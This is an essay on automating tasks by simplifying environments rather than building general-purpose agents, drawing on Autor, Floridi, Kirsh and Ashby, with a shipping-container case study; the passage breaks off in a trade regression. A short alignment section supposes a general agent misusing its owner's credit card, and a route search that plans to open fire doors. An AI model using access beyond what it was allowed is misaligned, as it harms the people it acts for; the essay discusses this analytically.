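# Does restructuring environments for machines reduce the need for general-purpose agents?

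## Two ways to automate a task

Engineers can automate a task by building a machine capable enough to work in the existing environment, or by changing the environment so that a less capable machine can do the job. Most automation mixes the two. The balance between them has become important because companies are now building AI systems intended for almost any task in almost any setting, and a job that a simple machine can do in a rearranged setting seems not to need such a system.

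The economist David Autor (2014) illustrated the difference with car windshields in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. In car factories, robots fit the windshields as new vehicles move down the assembly line. When a windshield later cracks, the repair company sends a technician. The glass is much the same in both cases, but the technician has to take out the broken pane, prepare the frame and fit a new pane, on a car of any make and in any condition. Autor judged that this took far more adaptability than any robot of the time had. The factory arranges the work in advance so that the robot gets an identical frame, clean, empty and in the same position, thousands of times.

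### Polanyi's paradox

The technician's advantage over the robot is an example of Polanyi's paradox. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of a driver's skill, which schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace. People also rely on such knowledge, which philosophers call tacit, to recognize faces and ride bicycles without being able to state the rules they follow.

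For most of the history of computing this was a practical obstacle, because programming a computer meant telling it, step by step, what to do. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) built a theory of computers and jobs on that fact in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They called a task "routine" if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules, and they traced such machines back to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. They called a task "nonroutine" if nobody understands its rules well enough to write them down. Their examples included driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal check.

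One of their examples of a routine task is moving a windshield into place on an assembly line. The same job is nonroutine in a customer's driveway. Whether a task is routine depends partly on its surroundings, so engineers can sometimes make a nonroutine task routine by changing the surroundings, without learning anything new about how people do it.

### Changing the surroundings

Autor's 2014 paper described two ways engineers deal with the paradox. The first is environmental control, in which they simplify the surroundings so that the machine never meets situations where a person would draw on tacit knowledge. The second is machine learning, in which a program infers how to do the task from examples, so nobody has to state the rules. Autor described environmental control as accepting the paradox and machine learning as trying to get around it. Environment restructuring is a broader term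 than environmental control, covering any change to objects, places, rules or interfaces that lets a less capable machine do a task.

Paved roads are an everyday example of adapting the environment to a machine. A modern car is efficient and reliable but, as Autor pointed out, useless without a smooth, hard surface, which nature almost never provides. People therefore leveled the ground and covered it with asphalt. Impervious surfaces, mostly roads and parking lots, cover 43,000 square miles of the lower 48 United States, roughly the area of Ohio, according to a figure Autor took from Wikipedia. A vehicle that could cross open country as fast as a family car travels on a road would have to be much more capable. Even on pavement, a driver still has to steer the car through traffic. Autor found the same principle at work in Kiva's warehouse robots, which carry shelves across a level floor,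 and in Google's self-driving car, which relied on detailed maps prepared in advance.

Sometimes automating a task involves changing a procedure rather than a place. Cash machines took over many of bank tellers' functions although, as Autor and colleagues noted, they cannot verify a signature or make polite conversation while counting out the money. They did not have to, because banks gave customers a card and a code to type in. On this view, it is a fallacy to assume that a computer must reproduce everything a person does before it can take over the person's task.

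Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, described the same choice before the term existed, in a 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" He wrote that "We can adapt organism to environment or environment to organism." When a living thing or a machine faces complex, changing surroundings, people can design adaptive mechanisms into it or make the surroundings simpler and more stable. The economist Richard Langlois reproduces the passage in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002). Autor and colleagues credited Simon with the point in a footnote and summarized it as "environmental control is a substitute for flexibility".

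Langlois illustrated Simon's choice with the crossing of the American continent. The early western explorers relied on their legs, which could adapt to the terrain. Once enough people were moving west to make it worthwhile, railroad companies altered the terrain by laying track. This let them run a machine that was very fast and carried a great deal but could travel only on the track.

Simon recommended simplifying the environment even though he expected machines to become much more capable. In the same essay, he forecast that within 25 years people would have the technical means to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". That forecast was much too early, but it means that Simon expected both options to be open and people to choose between them on economic grounds.

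### Enveloping

*Children of the Fourth Revolution*, by the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011), calls restructuring "enveloping" and gives it a much larger role. In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. Floridi uses "enveloping" to mean fitting the world to the limited capacities of machines. The household example is the dishwasher, a robot that comes with its envelope. A machine that washed up at the sink would have to recognize a wine glass, grip it without breaking it and check whether it was clean. A dishwasher does none of this. A person loads the dishes into racks inside a closed box, and the racks hold them where the water will reach them.

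By 2011, Floridi argued, enveloping had spread far beyond kitchens and factories. If drones and driverless vehicles were getting about with less and less trouble, the reason was that their surroundings had come to suit them, and not that anyone had produced real machine intelligence. The surroundings need not be physical either. Floridi, in *Enveloping the World*, gave financial markets as one example of a setting in which all the relevant data may be machine-readable, so that programs can decide and act in fractions of a second. Floridi (2016), in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, applied the argument to industrial robots. Such robots do not assemble cars out in the open; they succeed because people have put artificial environments around them. (People may then have to adjust to those environments too, as Floridi had warned in 2011.)

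Autor and Floridi described the same practice but made different claims about it. Autor treated it as one of two methods, which engineers choose when it suits the task. Floridi claimed that machines were becoming more successful because their surroundings were changing. This is hard to test because the machines were changing at the same time, and Floridi gave examples but did not measure how much each change had contributed. The dishwasher fits his claim well, but the driverless car fits it less closely because even a car that follows a map has to brake for pedestrians, whose behavior is not standardized.

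### Learning from examples

Both authors wrote when machine learning was weak. Autor used the problem of recognizing a chair to explain the method and the doubts about it. A programmer writing rules might define a chair as an object with legs, arms, a seat and a back. Many chairs lack one of these, so the program misses them, but if the programmer relaxes the rule, the program counts tables as chairs. Machine learning replaces the definition with a large set of images that people have labeled. From these, the program estimates which features make an object more or less likely to be a chair, and it applies the result to new objects.

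In 2014 the results were uneven. IBM's Watson had beaten human champions at *Jeopardy!*, but it answered "Toronto" in a category about U.S. cities. A Google team had needed 16,000 processors to identify cats in YouTube images. Autor suspected that the problem was more fundamental than a shortage of data or computing power. A chair is defined by its purpose, which is sitting, and a traffic cone looks a little like a chair but is poorly suited to that purpose. A program that only compares features might never capture this distinction. Computer scientists disagreed about the method's prospects. Some expected it to match or exceed human ability with larger databases and faster machines, while others thought it would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions.

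Ten years later, the assessment had changed. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) called AI "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge" but weak at handling facts and numbers and at following rules, which were strengths of older computers. As of late 2026, general models work as agents on computers and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved famous open problems in mathematics.

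This removes one argument for restructuring but not the others. A car maker who wanted robots to fit windshields in 2014 had to control the environment, because no robot could do the job otherwise. Where a general model can now do the work in a setting made for people, restructuring is worthwhile only if it is cheaper, faster, more reliable or safer. Engineers can also combine the two routes by putting a learned system into a simplified setting, where it will meet fewer of the exceptions that worried the skeptics.

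The routes also differ in a way that Autor noted in a footnote as an irony. A program that learns from examples gives its programmers no explanation of why it does what it does. Machine learning gets round Polanyi's paradox by moving the tacit knowledge from the worker to the machine, where the designers still cannot read it.

### General-purpose agents, narrow systems and alignment

A narrow system is a machine that does one task, or a few closely related ones, under conditions its designers have fixed. A general-purpose agent is a machine that pursues goals across many kinds of tasks and settings without anyone rebuilding it for each. Real systems fall at many points on the scale between these two. This scale differs from Autor's division between controlled environments and machine learning, since a program that has learned to recognize chairs, and can do nothing else, is both learned and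 narrow. Showing that machine learning can replace restructuring in some task therefore doesn't show that the task needs a general-purpose agent.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. How much work this takes depends a good deal on where the system falls on the scale. Floridi wrote that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, would clean the floor increasingly well but would never book itself a holiday with its owner's credit card. Nobody had to train the Roomba to leave the card alone, because it had no means of using one. An agent that can make bookings and payments could use the card, so its good conduct has to come from its goals or from limits that somebody places on it. Because such an agent works in many settings, its designers cannot list beforehand all the situations in which those goals will have to hold.

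### Three separate questions

Drawing a conclusion about AI risk from the windshield robot requires answering three separate questions: whether simple machines can do the work, whether that removes the need for general-purpose agents, and whether the world is safer as a result. A yes to one does not settle the others.

On the assembly line, restructuring plainly replaces general ability. Whether it does so in a particular task is an engineering question, which we can answer by looking at a case and working out what the machine no longer has to do and what people still do around it.

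Whether restructuring lowers demand for general-purpose agents across the whole economy depends on the work that narrow machines leave over. In a 1960 essay quoted by Langlois, Simon supposed that computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. The share of bookkeepers among employees should then fall and the share of stenographers should rise, even though the computer is better at both jobs, because its advantage is greater in bookkeeping. By the same reasoning, narrow machines that take over the work best suited to them can raise demand for whatever can do the rest. Langlois expected people to do the rest, and expected machines to stay specialized for economic reasons, however capable AI might become. But a general-purpose agent that cost less than a person could do this flexible work instead,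 and could also help design the restructured settings. Demand for general-purpose agents may therefore be high even in an economy with many narrow robots.

A narrow machine in a controlled setting is usually easier to specify and test, but that does not make the whole arrangement safe. Floridi's examples of pressing problems in highly enveloped environments include cyber-security and financial markets, and a trading program without general intelligence can still lose a great deal of money in a few seconds. Safety also depends on the general-purpose agents that remain. If restructuring takes away their predictable tasks, they will spend more of their time on unpredictable ones, where it is hardest to specify in advance what they should do.

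## How a simpler environment lowers the ability a machine needs

*Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself*, by the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1996), gives a precise way to describe how changing the surroundings makes a task easier. Kirsh wrote about animals and people, but he took his tools from computer science and economics, and they also apply to robots.

On his account, a creature can improve its prospects by adapting to its surroundings, moving somewhere else, or changing its surroundings. Changing them is useful because no body is good at everything. Legs built for speed on flat ground are unlikely to be agile on rocks, but an animal that clears a path through the rocks can keep using the legs it has. Engineers have the same three options. A company uses the second, moving somewhere else, when it keeps its driverless cars inside a geofence, a boundary on a map outside which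 they will not drive themselves.

### The task as a graph

Kirsh distinguished a creature's whole surroundings from a task environment, meaning the states, actions and outcomes that matter to one task. A lizard catches prey and hides from predators on the same patch of ground, but each task has its own task environment.

He represented a task environment as a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a state in which the agent has to choose what to do, and each arrow is an action leading to another state. A full description also needs a starting state, a test for whether the task is finished, a rule giving the result of each action, and a measure of what the task takes, such as steps, energy or time. The agent does the task by following arrows from the start to a finishing state. For example, a nesting bird starts with a bare branch and the twigs, feathers and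 dirt within reach, and its choices include which item to fetch and where to put it.

A robot that carries medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to a ward may have states such as standing at a closed door or waiting for an elevator. Engineers can improve how the robot chooses among the moves available in each state, or they can restructure the hospital, which changes the states and moves themselves. No move within the task can make that second kind of change, so Kirsh called such changes task-external actions, and he described several kinds.

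An agent can remove starting states by refusing hard cases, a strategy Kirsh named "Just Say No". For example, a beaver passes over a stream that looks too difficult to dam. Similarly, the hospital could send its robot out only at night, when the corridors are nearly empty. Nothing physical has to change, but refusing cases has drawbacks. In Kirsh's example, a lower-ranking male that backs away from fights avoids injury but gives up access to several females. The hospital would still need someone to deliver medicines during the day.

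Routine maintenance prevents awkward situations in which an agent would have to choose what to do. Squirrels clear rotting vegetation out of their burrows, and porters can keep carts out of a robot's way.

Tools change the available actions, but they can also add decisions, so restructuring an environment does not always make a task smaller. New Caledonian crows make hooks from living twigs and cut probes about 20 centimeters long from the barbed leaves of the screw pine, which lets them reach insects deep inside holes. A chimpanzee with a hammer stone has to distinguish nuts it can crack without the stone, nuts that need it and nuts that will not crack at all, and it may also have to look after the stone. If the hospital gives its robot a radio link that opens doors, the route gets shorter, but the robot now needs a procedure for when the link fails.

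The last kind of change Kirsh describes, scouting ahead, alters what the agent can expect from its actions. In his example, a lion that attacks a herd from the left flank can expect a return of 4.5 units. If it first climbs a hill to see how the herd is arranged, it can choose the better flank, and its expected return rises to 5. The climb is worth making if the effort reduces the return by less than 0.5 units. This is the least convincing case of changing an environment, because only the lion's knowledge changes. Kirsh answered that a task's graph includes the expected value of each state, so new information alters the graph. The maps prepared in advance for Google's self-driving car served a similar purpose.

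### Fewer chances to fail

A smaller graph, with fewer choice points, can make the same robot more reliable. Suppose the hospital robot meets ten choice points on its route, handles each one correctly 95% of the time, and fails the delivery if it gets any of them wrong. If the errors are independent, it succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The hospital then props the doors open, reserves an elevator and marks out a lane, which leaves four choice points. The robot now succeeds with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

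To succeed 81% of the time on the original route, the robot would have to handle each choice point correctly about 98% of the time, cutting its error rate from 5% to about 2%. Alternatively, the hospital could accept the old success rate of 60% and buy a less capable robot, because a machine that is right only 88% of the time at each point does as well on the shorter route as the 95% machine did on the longer one.

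The gain depends on which choice points engineers remove. Suppose the robot chooses correctly 99.5% of the time at six of the ten points and 90% of the time at the other four. Its success rate on the whole task is about 64%. Removing all six easy points raises this only to about 66%, because nearly all the failures come from the four hard ones. The easy points are often the easiest to remove, so counting the points removed can greatly overstate the gain.

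The calculation also assumes that every mistake is final. A robot that notices and corrects half of its mistakes is in effect right 97.5% of the time at each point, and it completes the original ten-point route about 78% of the time. Better error recovery can therefore help almost as much as removing six choice points, without changing the building.

### The same choices with less mental work

Some changes leave the graph unchanged but make the choices easier to work out. Kirsh called this improving the "cognitive congeniality" of an environment. His clearest example is the game of 15, in which two players take turns picking cards numbered from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three cards that add up to 15 wins. Most people find it hard. But if the cards are laid out in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, the game becomes tic-tac-toe. The possible moves and winning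 positions are the same, but the player can see a threat instead of calculating it.

People make such changes to their surroundings all the time. When Kirsh's subjects counted 30 mixed coins without pointing at or touching them, they got the total wrong more than half the time. Pointing cut the error rate to about 35%, and moving the coins cut it to about 20%. In a pilot study, people looked for the longest of 20 scattered sticks. Those who could not point at, touch or rearrange them took over 55% more time and made more than three times as many errors as those who could handle the sticks freely. The experiments measured human memory and attention, so the figures do not carry over to machines.

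The same principle applies to machines, although what makes a task easier depends on who or what is doing it. A computer gains little from the magic square, because it can add three numbers as easily as it can check a line. A barcode on a box of medicine is useless to most people, but it lets a robot with a scanner identify the box without having to recognize its appearance. The robot can still take the box to all the same places.

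*The Intelligent Use of Space* (Kirsh, 1995) compares such changes to jigs, the devices that hold a workpiece steady or guide a tool. A physical jig, such as a vise or a drawer slide, limits what an agent can do, while an informational jig limits or directs what the agent perceives as its options. A guide rail works on a robot that has no sensors, but a painted line works only on a robot that can detect it. A hospital that relies on painted lines therefore needs less reasoning from its robot, but the robot must still be able to see the lines.

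### Disturbances and responses

Kirsh's graph shows where a machine has to choose, but not the minimum it must be able to do. The law of requisite variety, a theorem from cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), sets that minimum. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, named the law and published it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in 1956.

Picture a table in which each row is a disturbance, meaning something the surroundings may do, and each column is a response open to the machine. Each cell gives the outcome of that combination. The machine sees which row has come up and picks a column. Ashby's theorem has a condition: no column may contain the same outcome twice, so no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. A machine with only one response will then get as many outcomes as there are disturbances. With several responses,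 it can produce a given outcome at most once per column. It follows that

distinct outcomes ≥ disturbances ÷ responses.

Suppose six conditions on the hospital robot's route can each be in one of two states, such as a door being open or shut, or an elevator being free or busy. Together they make 2⁶ = 64 possible disturbances. If the hospital will accept two outcomes, say on time and slightly late, the robot needs at least 64 ÷ 2 = 32 responses. If the hospital holds three of the six conditions fixed, only 2³ = 8 disturbances remain and the minimum falls to 4. Each two-state condition the hospital fixes halves the minimum.

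Ashby stressed that the law of requisite variety does not depend on experiment, because it concerns which arrangements are possible in a table. No invention can overturn it, and it applies to a general-purpose agent just as it does to a thermostat. Such an agent copes with a varied environment by having many responses, and restructuring the environment reduces the number it needs.

The law also limits what a machine can do with too little information, because a machine cannot match its response to a disturbance it has not detected. One of Ashby's exercises concerns a ship whose bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second. Together, these choices amount to about 6.3 bits per second. Experience had shown these controls to be enough, so the figure is an estimate of how much variety gusts, traffic and shoals normally present.

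Ashby's condition often fails because one response can serve for many disturbances. He extended the theorem to cover this case. If each outcome appears k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes is the number of disturbances divided by k times the number of responses. With k = 4, the robot facing 64 disturbances needs at least 8 responses instead of 32. Engineers can therefore reduce the number of responses a machine needs, without removing any disturbances, by arranging its surroundings so that each response works in more cases. Rails do this by steering a cart back on course after a bump from either side, and a dishwasher rack does it by exposing dishes of many shapes to the same spray.

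Heylighen and Joslyn's *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Principia Cybernetica Web) rejects a stronger form of the law that many people quote, in which a controller must have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. It rejects that form because it leaves out this kind of buffering. The counterexample is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, which is normally enough for it to find food and avoid poisons in a complex environment.

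Even in its correct form, the law covers only the number of responses, not how hard it is to choose among them. A robot could look up 32 responses in a short table, while a doctor deciding whether to operate has only two options but may need years of training to choose between them. Understanding how restructuring makes choosing easier therefore requires looking at the environment's structure as well as its size.

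### What a machine can safely ignore

*Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) defines an environment as a set of states and a set of actions, and a policy as a rule that assigns an action to every state. A detailed environment reduces to a simpler one if its states can be grouped so that acting and then grouping gives the same result as grouping and then acting. In symbols, π(a′(s′)) = a(π(s′)), where π is the grouping, s′ is a detailed state, and a′ is the detailed version of the simple action a. A policy that solves the simpler environment then also solves the detailed one, so the machine can ignore differences between states in the same group.

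A machine can need a much smaller policy when its task splits into parts that do not interfere with each other. Agre and Horswill considered a car driving through a grid of eight by eight city blocks. A policy that treats every position separately needs 64 entries. But the car can change its row without changing its column, so it can reach the right row and then the right column using 8 + 8 = 16 entries. Adding a third independent coordinate of the same size would raise the figures to 512 and 24. Closing a single street undoes some of this reduction, because the right move along a row may then depend on the column. Much restructuring prevents such interactions, for instance by giving each activity its own place, time or set of tools.

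Agre and Horswill tried the idea out in Toast, a program that plays a short-order cook in a simulated kitchen. In one run it made an omelet, two pancakes and a slice of toast, set the table and cleaned up, switching between dishes while butter melted and bread browned. It stored no plan. At each step it picked a food already in preparation and looked up the next action in a table. If the action needed a spoon and the spoon was dirty, it washed the spoon.

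Toast, Agre and Horswill's simulated cook, could be a simple program because its kitchen was orderly. An egg always went from unbroken to broken to beaten to cooked, with one possible action at each stage. Eggs were interchangeable, and any tool could be washed and reused. However, Agre and Horswill wrote these regularities into the simulation, and a real cook has to deal with rotten eggs and eggs on the floor. Toast demonstrates how little ability a machine needs in surroundings this regular, but not how to keep a real kitchen that way.

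### Keeping the surroundings stable

Hammond and Converse (1991), in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, pointed out that an agent that works in one place for a long time can create and maintain regularities there. Kitchens, for example, stay orderly because someone keeps them that way. Most AI research on planning had instead assumed that an agent looks for regularities in the world and uses them. Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, had already classified kinds of stability, matched each to ways of increasing it, and outlined the trade-offs for learning and planning.

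Agre and Horswill cited *The stabilization of environments* (1995), by Hammond, Converse and Grass, for the term "stabilization" when discussing habits of upkeep such as restocking a pantry and putting things back where they belong. They wrote that such habits lead to recurring situations and routine patterns instead of "a constant stream of unique puzzles".

Kirsh explained that an agent has fewer contingencies to prepare for, and its plans can be shorter, if it keeps returning its surroundings to states it already knows how to handle. In Agre and Horswill's example, a driver who always puts the flashlight back in the car and keeps its batteries fresh does not have to plan for a breakdown in the dark before every trip.

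Maintaining the environment also helps machines that learn from experience. In his 1996 paper, Kirsh noted that even a practiced agent will sometimes mistake a new case for a familiar one, with bad results. Maintenance makes new cases rarer, so the agent spends more of its time on cases it has practiced, but it does not make the agent better at recognizing new ones.

Stabilization also takes ability, because a machine that tidies up after itself must recognize when things are out of place and be able to put them back. It makes sense when restoring order is easier than coping with disorder. For example, anyone who can use a kitchen knife can return it to a drawer, which takes less time than searching the whole kitchen for it later. In the hospital, a robot that can follow a clear lane may be unable to move an abandoned bed out of it. The robot can then get by with less ability only as long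 as someone else keeps the lane clear.

### Searching for a better environment

In these examples, a person or an animal thinks of a useful change and makes it. Researchers have also formalized the choice of changes. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes, 2009) considers an interested party, the designer, who can make limited changes to an agent's environment to influence what the agent does. The designer has to predict how the agent will respond to each change and pick the one with the best result. A designer who does not know exactly how the agent makes its decisions can try a change, observe the agent's response and use it to choose the next change.

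Keren and colleagues (2017), in *Equi-Reward Utility Maximizing Design in Stochastic Environments*, studied the case where the designer and the agent want the same thing and chance affects the results of actions. They searched through sequences of possible modifications for the one that would let the agent do best, and one of their test problems was a vacuum-cleaning robot. Twenty optional changes to a building give just over a million possible buildings (2²⁰), and the designer has to work out how well the robot would do in each. To shorten the search, Keren and colleagues used estimates to discard many combinations without examining them fully. Other researchers apply similar searches to the layout of robot warehouses.

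A designer can also proceed by trial and error. In *On the Origin of Environments by Means of Natural Selection* (2001), Moshe Sipper used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the better candidates in each generation, to shape a simulated robot's environment rather than the robot. Sipper presented three simple experiments to illustrate the approach.

In *Hammers for Robots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2021) studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. They divided the program's environment into an external world, which is hard to change, and the tools the program uses to act on it, which people can redesign. Twelve people tried out their system by designing a two-dimensional racecar for a program that was learning to drive. Law and colleagues also describe earlier work in which programs that adjusted a robot's body while learning to control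 it earned higher rewards and learned some movement tasks faster, although the combined search sometimes got stuck on a mediocre design. A better wheel can leave the program that steers a robot with less to learn, even though the wheel could count as part of either the machine or its surroundings.

All these methods need a description of the task and of the available changes. They can find the best of a million hospital layouts by the measure someone gives them, but they cannot account for anything that measure leaves out.

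### Who handles the difficulty instead

When a disturbance no longer reaches a machine, something else has stopped it. Agre and Horswill gave the example of infection in hospitals. Hospitals maintain sterile conditions, although staff could in principle let germs spread, watch every patient continuously and treat each infection when it became severe. Since nobody can see whether a surface is sterile, staff follow fixed practices. They wash and wear gloves, wrap clean instruments in paper, and disinfect rooms on a schedule whether or not the rooms are dirty. Many people follow these rules all day, and would do so even if the hospital briefly had no patients, so the surgeon has one less thing to think about while operating.

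Restructuring an environment can reduce the total difficulty as well as move it. A wall keeps out many kinds of disturbance, and its builder does not need a separate response to each. A level floor takes one construction job and occasional repairs, and it removes thousands of small decisions about footing for every robot that crosses it. These are examples of the buffering that the strong form of Ashby's law leaves out. Other kinds of restructuring mostly move the work. If the robot's lane stays clear only because porters keep removing beds, carts and visitors' bags, the porters now deal with nearly all the variety that the robot used to face.

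The ability a simpler machine lacks matters again when the arrangements break down. The hospital robot's four responses were enough for 8 disturbances. If a power failure or a porters' strike brings back all 64, then under Ashby's original condition those four responses will lead to at least 64 ÷ 4 = 16 different outcomes, of which the hospital can accept two. A machine with 32 responses might have been adequate. Anyone who buys the simpler robot therefore needs a way to detect such a change in conditions and stop the robot safely.

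A change can also help with one task and do harm elsewhere. In Kirsh's example, chimpanzees leave a good nutcracking stone where they will need it again. This saves them a search, but predators may also use the stone to work out where to wait. He counted a redesign as an improvement only if no other task suffers, or if the gains outweigh the losses across all the creature's tasks. Propping open the hospital's doors would raise the robot's success rate, but some may be fire doors, and others may separate infectious patients from the rest of the ward.

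A graph of how to get medicines from the pharmacy to the ward does not show that doors also contain fires and infections, so even a perfect search of it could produce a plan to open every door. The person or general-purpose agent that redesigns the building for a delivery robot has to know what else the doors are for before approving such a change, even though the robot can work without that knowledge.

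## Shipping containers and the standard object

From the 1950s onward, shipping companies, ports and railroads rebuilt much of the world's freight transport around one kind of metal box, a far larger restructuring than that of a hospital corridor. The machines that moved the box needed very little ability of their own, and people drove nearly all of them.

### Loading a ship by hand

Before the container, gangs of dockworkers loaded most manufactured goods piece by piece. Trucks and trains brought the goods to the waterfront, where workers counted them and stored them until the ship came in. One gang on the quay bundled the items onto pallets, and a crane lifted the pallets into the hold. There a second gang took the pallets apart and stowed every barrel, sack and coil of wire separately, so that nothing could shift in a storm and unbalance the ship. At the destination, other gangs reversed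 the process. A review in The New York Review of Books repeats an example from the economist Marc Levinson of a small ship that carried 5,015 tons of cargo as 194,582 separate items, which weighed between 50 and 60 pounds each on average.

A machine doing this job would have needed something close to general physical skill, because almost every item differed from the last in shape, weight and fragility. People had that skill, but the work was slow and expensive. A typical transatlantic cargo ship spent as much time in port as at sea. Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2015), in *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade*, cite a 1964 breakdown of the cost of sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, in France. The ocean crossing accounted for 24% of the total and the ports for 49%.

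The old method lasted well into the container era. The MARE Report's *Stevedores, Longshoremen and Dockers* (2019) includes the recollections of a seaman who joined the cargo ship *London Statesman* in Brooklyn in 1969. Gangs still loaded and unloaded every piece of its cargo, and each round trip to the Far East took five and a half months.

### How the container works

In April 1956 Malcom McLean, who ran a trucking business in North Carolina, sent 58 aluminum truck bodies from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker, the *Ideal-X*. McLean wanted to avoid congested highways by shipping trailers down the coast, and he had the wheels removed so that the trailers took up less space and could be stacked.

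A modern container has fixed outside dimensions and a steel fitting with holes at each corner. Everything that handles the container holds it by those fittings. Marc Levinson's *The Box* describes how a ship is unloaded. The crane operator runs a trolley along a boom until it is above the ship, then lowers a spreader, a steel frame that locks onto a container's four top corners. The operator lifts the container, brings it back over the quay and sets it on a waiting vehicle. The cycle takes two minutes or less, so each crane moves 30 to 40 containers an hour. The vehicle drives to the storage yard, where a second crane stacks the container. Later that crane puts it on a chassis, a wheeled steel frame pulled by a truck, or a truck takes it to a low-slung rail wagon built for containers.

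On the ship's deck, workers fasten each box to the one beneath it with twist locks, which fit into the corner holes and turn to grip. Below deck, most container ships have cell guides, vertical steel rails that steer each box into its slot and hold it there. The crane driver does not have to line up the box exactly, because the rails correct small errors.

None of this equipment has to deal with what is in a box. In Agre and Horswill's terms, thousands of kinds of cargo reduce to a single state, "a container", and the same action works for all of them. A few differences still matter. Refrigerated boxes need power, dangerous goods have to travel apart from anything that could make an explosion more likely, and heavy boxes affect the ship's balance. Planners account for these differences in a computer file before the ship arrives, so the crane driver only needs to know which box comes next.

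People also have to keep the boxes standard. The United States Maritime Alliance's *Master Contract*, an agreement between employers and dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts, lists the damage that makes a container unsafe. Major damage includes a corner fitting too bent to enter a ship's cell or a box too misshapen for a spreader to lift, but not ordinary dents and wear. The repair rules keep the box strong enough to be safe and protect the features that the machines depend on.

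### Why rival sizes had to lose

A standard box saves work only if the equipment at both ends fits it. In the 1950s every shipping company picked a size that suited its own operations. McLean's company switched from 33-foot boxes to 35-foot ones, the longest that US highways allowed. Its Pacific rival, Matson, started carrying 24-foot boxes to Honolulu in 1958, according to MarineLink. Other companies preferred much smaller boxes that a forklift could move. Each carrier could handle only its own containers and had to return the empties to where they came from.

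Each of these choices made sense for the company that made it, but they kept boxes from moving freely between companies. The corners of a 24-foot box are in the wrong places for a spreader, chassis or ship's cell made for 35 feet. A port that served both companies would have needed two sets of equipment, and a railroad would have had to guess which wagons to buy. As long as several sizes competed, anyone who invested in one risked owning equipment that didn't fit other companies' boxes.

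The US government pushed the industry toward standard sizes. In 1961 the Federal Maritime Board settled on containers 8 feet wide, 8 feet high and 10, 20, 30 or 40 feet long, and announced that only ships designed for those sizes could receive construction subsidies. These lengths can be combined, so two 20-foot boxes can replace one 40-foot box. The list left out McLean's 35-foot containers and Matson's 24-foot ones. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted the same lengths in 1964, along with some smaller sizes that the Europeans favored, and agreed on strength and lifting requirements in 1965. The full set of standards was not ready until 1970. Levinson writes that even the design of the corner fitting took years of dispute.

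The benefit came from everyone building for the same lengths, 20 and 40 feet, though nothing in this history shows that these were the best possible ones. Leasing companies could buy containers in large numbers and rent them out, so a shipper no longer had to own any. International container services began in 1966, and Bernhofen and colleagues count 122 of 157 countries that had handled containers at a port or rail terminal by 1983.

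### What the box saved

Levinson's best-known figures compare loading costs in 1956. Loose cargo cost $5.83 a ton to load onto a medium-sized ship, while loading the *Ideal-X* cost 15.8 cents a ton, about a thirty-seventh as much. These figures leave out the work of filling the truck bodies beforehand and what McLean paid for the boxes and for converting the tanker. But the *Ideal-X* was a makeshift ship, and the savings grew once companies had proper equipment. The first crane built for containers started work in January 1959. It could load a 40,000-pound box every three minutes, or 400 tons an hour, more than 40 times what a gang could load with a ship's own winches.

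The consulting firm McKinsey measured the change in Britain and Europe over the first five years of international container shipping. Bernhofen and colleagues compiled these figures from its 1972 report:

| | 1965 | 1970/71 |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo handled by dock labor, tons per hour | 1.7 | 30 |
| European ports loading for Australia | 11 | 3 |
| Insurance on imports, Australia–Europe trade, per ton | £0.24 | £0.04 |

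The journey time between Europe and Australia fell from 70 days to 34. Insurance also became cheaper. A joke about theft on the New York piers put a docker's pay at "twenty dollars a day and all the Scotch you could carry home", and one reason for the cheaper insurance was that a sealed box was harder to steal from.

The industry made these gains with human crane operators and no AI. *Trend Analysis of Automated Container Terminals in the World* (Takahashi, 2018) dates the opening of the first automated container terminal to 1993, in Rotterdam. The container had been in international use for 27 years by then.

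The box also reduced the savings from replacing the crane driver. Since October 2026, the top basic wage under the East Coast contract has been $54 an hour. At 30 to 40 boxes an hour, that is $1.35 to $1.80 per box, which may hold 25 tons of goods. Overtime, benefits and the other workers on the quay add a good deal to that. Even so, a machine with a driver's skill could save only a small part of the cost of moving a box, whereas in 1955 a machine with a longshoreman's skill could have done most of the work of loading a ship.

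### The effect on trade

Levinson thought it impossible to quantify how much the container mattered to the world economy. Bernhofen and colleagues tried to do so for trade. They searched industry journals for the year in which each country first handled containers at a seaport or railway terminal. They counted a pair of countries as containerized once both had done so, and they followed trade in about 500 products between 1962 and 1990. In simplified form, they estimated

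Δln(trade) = β₁Δcont + β₂(Δcont × prod) + controls.

Here cont changes from 0 to 1 when a pair of countries becomes containerized, and prod is 1 for products that German engineers had judged suitable for containers in 1968. β₁ is the extra growth in trade associated with adoption for any product, and β₂ is the further growth for products judged suitable. The controls account for trade agreements and for anything that affected a whole country or a whole product in a given period.

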